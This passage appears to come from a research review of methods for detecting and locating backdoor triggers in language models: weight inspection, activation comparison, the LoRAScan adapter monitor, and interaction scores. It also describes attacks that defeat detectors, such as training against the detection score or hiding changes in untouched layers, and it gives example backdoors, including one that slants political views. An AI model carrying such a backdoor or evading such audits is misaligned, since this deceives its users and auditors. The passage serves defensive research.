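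The main weakness of reading the weights is that an attacker can train against it. Two of Khilar's attacks defeated the method. In the first, the attacker left the first 13 layers unchanged while installing the backdoor, then added random noise or a clean model's weight changes to those layers. The method found no trigger token in any of the 16 models, although the clean weight changes destroyed the backdoor in four of the eight models that received them. In the second attack, the attacker penalized the method's score during training, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model trained with the penalty, but not in the combined score. Reporting a candidate from every part would have caught the trigger but would also have raised more false alarms. Khilar tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters.

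### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and look for the largest differences in activations.

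In one of the backdoors, the model expresses left-leaning policy views only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Complete triggers scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above.

Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked 518 groups of prompts that another language model had written without information about the backdoors. Groups related to each half of the trigger stood out separately. "Discussing education policy" scored 3.1 and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" scored 3.0, although neither half alone reliably activated the backdoor.

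If the trigger is a strict conjunction, the model's output doesn't change when only one half is present. But each half can look unusual on its own in the activations, so an auditor can look for them one at a time.

The evidence is limited. The signal was much weaker than for a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, where complete triggers scored 204. Haselhorst and colleagues had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include something similar. The method works best for triggers with a meaning, because an arbitrary string has no related topics and ordinary prompts wouldn't lead an auditor towards it.

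An attacker could try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, even the mildest setting reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. The group of Harry Potter prompts still ranked 9th or 31st out of 518, depending on which prompts the attacker used. The researchers didn't repeat this test on the conjunctive backdoor.

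### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

If a search fails, an auditor can monitor the model in use and try to catch the first triggered input. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. In its threat model, a user downloads a backdoored adapter from the internet and adds it to a trusted language model.

An adapter first compresses the model's internal activity into a small number of values. LoRAScan measures how large these values are at each token. If $M$ is the largest measurement in the prompt and $\bar{a}$ is the average, the score is

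$$M\log\left(1+\frac{M}{\bar{a}}\right).$$

A high score means the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens and much less to the others. LoRAScan calculates this score in the 5% of places where the score varies least on clean prompts, and rejects a prompt if the combined result is unusually high. Setting the cut-off requires only clean prompts.

LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts on 75 backdoored adapters, with few errors on clean prompts. The adapters covered five model families and three kinds of misbehaviour, which leaves five adapters for each combination. Apparently, each of the five used a different one of the five attacks that Obidov and colleagues describe, including the composite attack. If each attack supplied a fifth of the triggered prompts, LoRAScan must have rejected at least 92% of the composite ones, because it missed only 1.51% of all triggered prompts.

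A monitor like this can give an auditor the triggered input needed to compute interaction scores. If one word of a composite trigger is enough to raise the monitor's score, the auditor might also be able to search for the trigger by testing words separately, without waiting for the backdoor to activate.

### Interaction scores as a second step

Once any of these methods produces a prompt that activates the backdoor, the auditor knows what the misbehaviour looks like and can define a value function for it. If the trigger is a single strict conjunction, deleting words from the prompt is enough to find the trigger words. Interaction scores are more useful when the prompt contains only an approximate version of the trigger, or when it can activate the backdoor in several ways.

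Suppose a scanner returns a five-token string, and any three of the tokens are enough to fire the backdoor. Deleting one token has no effect, and every token has a Shapley value of 1/5, as it would in a strict conjunction of all five. The dividends tell the two rules apart:

| Size of set | Dividend if all five tokens are necessary | Dividend if any three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
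| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

Computing them takes 32 runs if the output isn't random. A filter that blocked only the full string would miss ten shorter triggers of three tokens each.

Triggered prompts also let an auditor study how the model responds internally. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features, to study a Latin trigger that makes Gaperon-8B switch to French. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but many of these had little effect on the switch. Removing features from the attention and feed-forward parts rarely stopped it, while removing selected features from the residual stream, which carries information between layers, reduced the rate of switching by up to 79 percentage points. Word-level interaction scores show which words matter,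 but not where in the model they are combined.

Interaction scores could also help before the backdoor has fired, if another method suggests possible parts of the trigger. The top 5% of prompt groups in Haselhorst and colleagues' test would be 26 groups, which form 325 pairs. An auditor could write prompts that combine each pair, then subtract the effects of the two groups alone from their combined effect. Testing every pair, every single group and a neutral prompt takes 352 conditions, or 7,040 runs with 20 replies per condition. This would work only if the new prompts met both conditions of the trigger and the auditor could recognise the misbehaviour.
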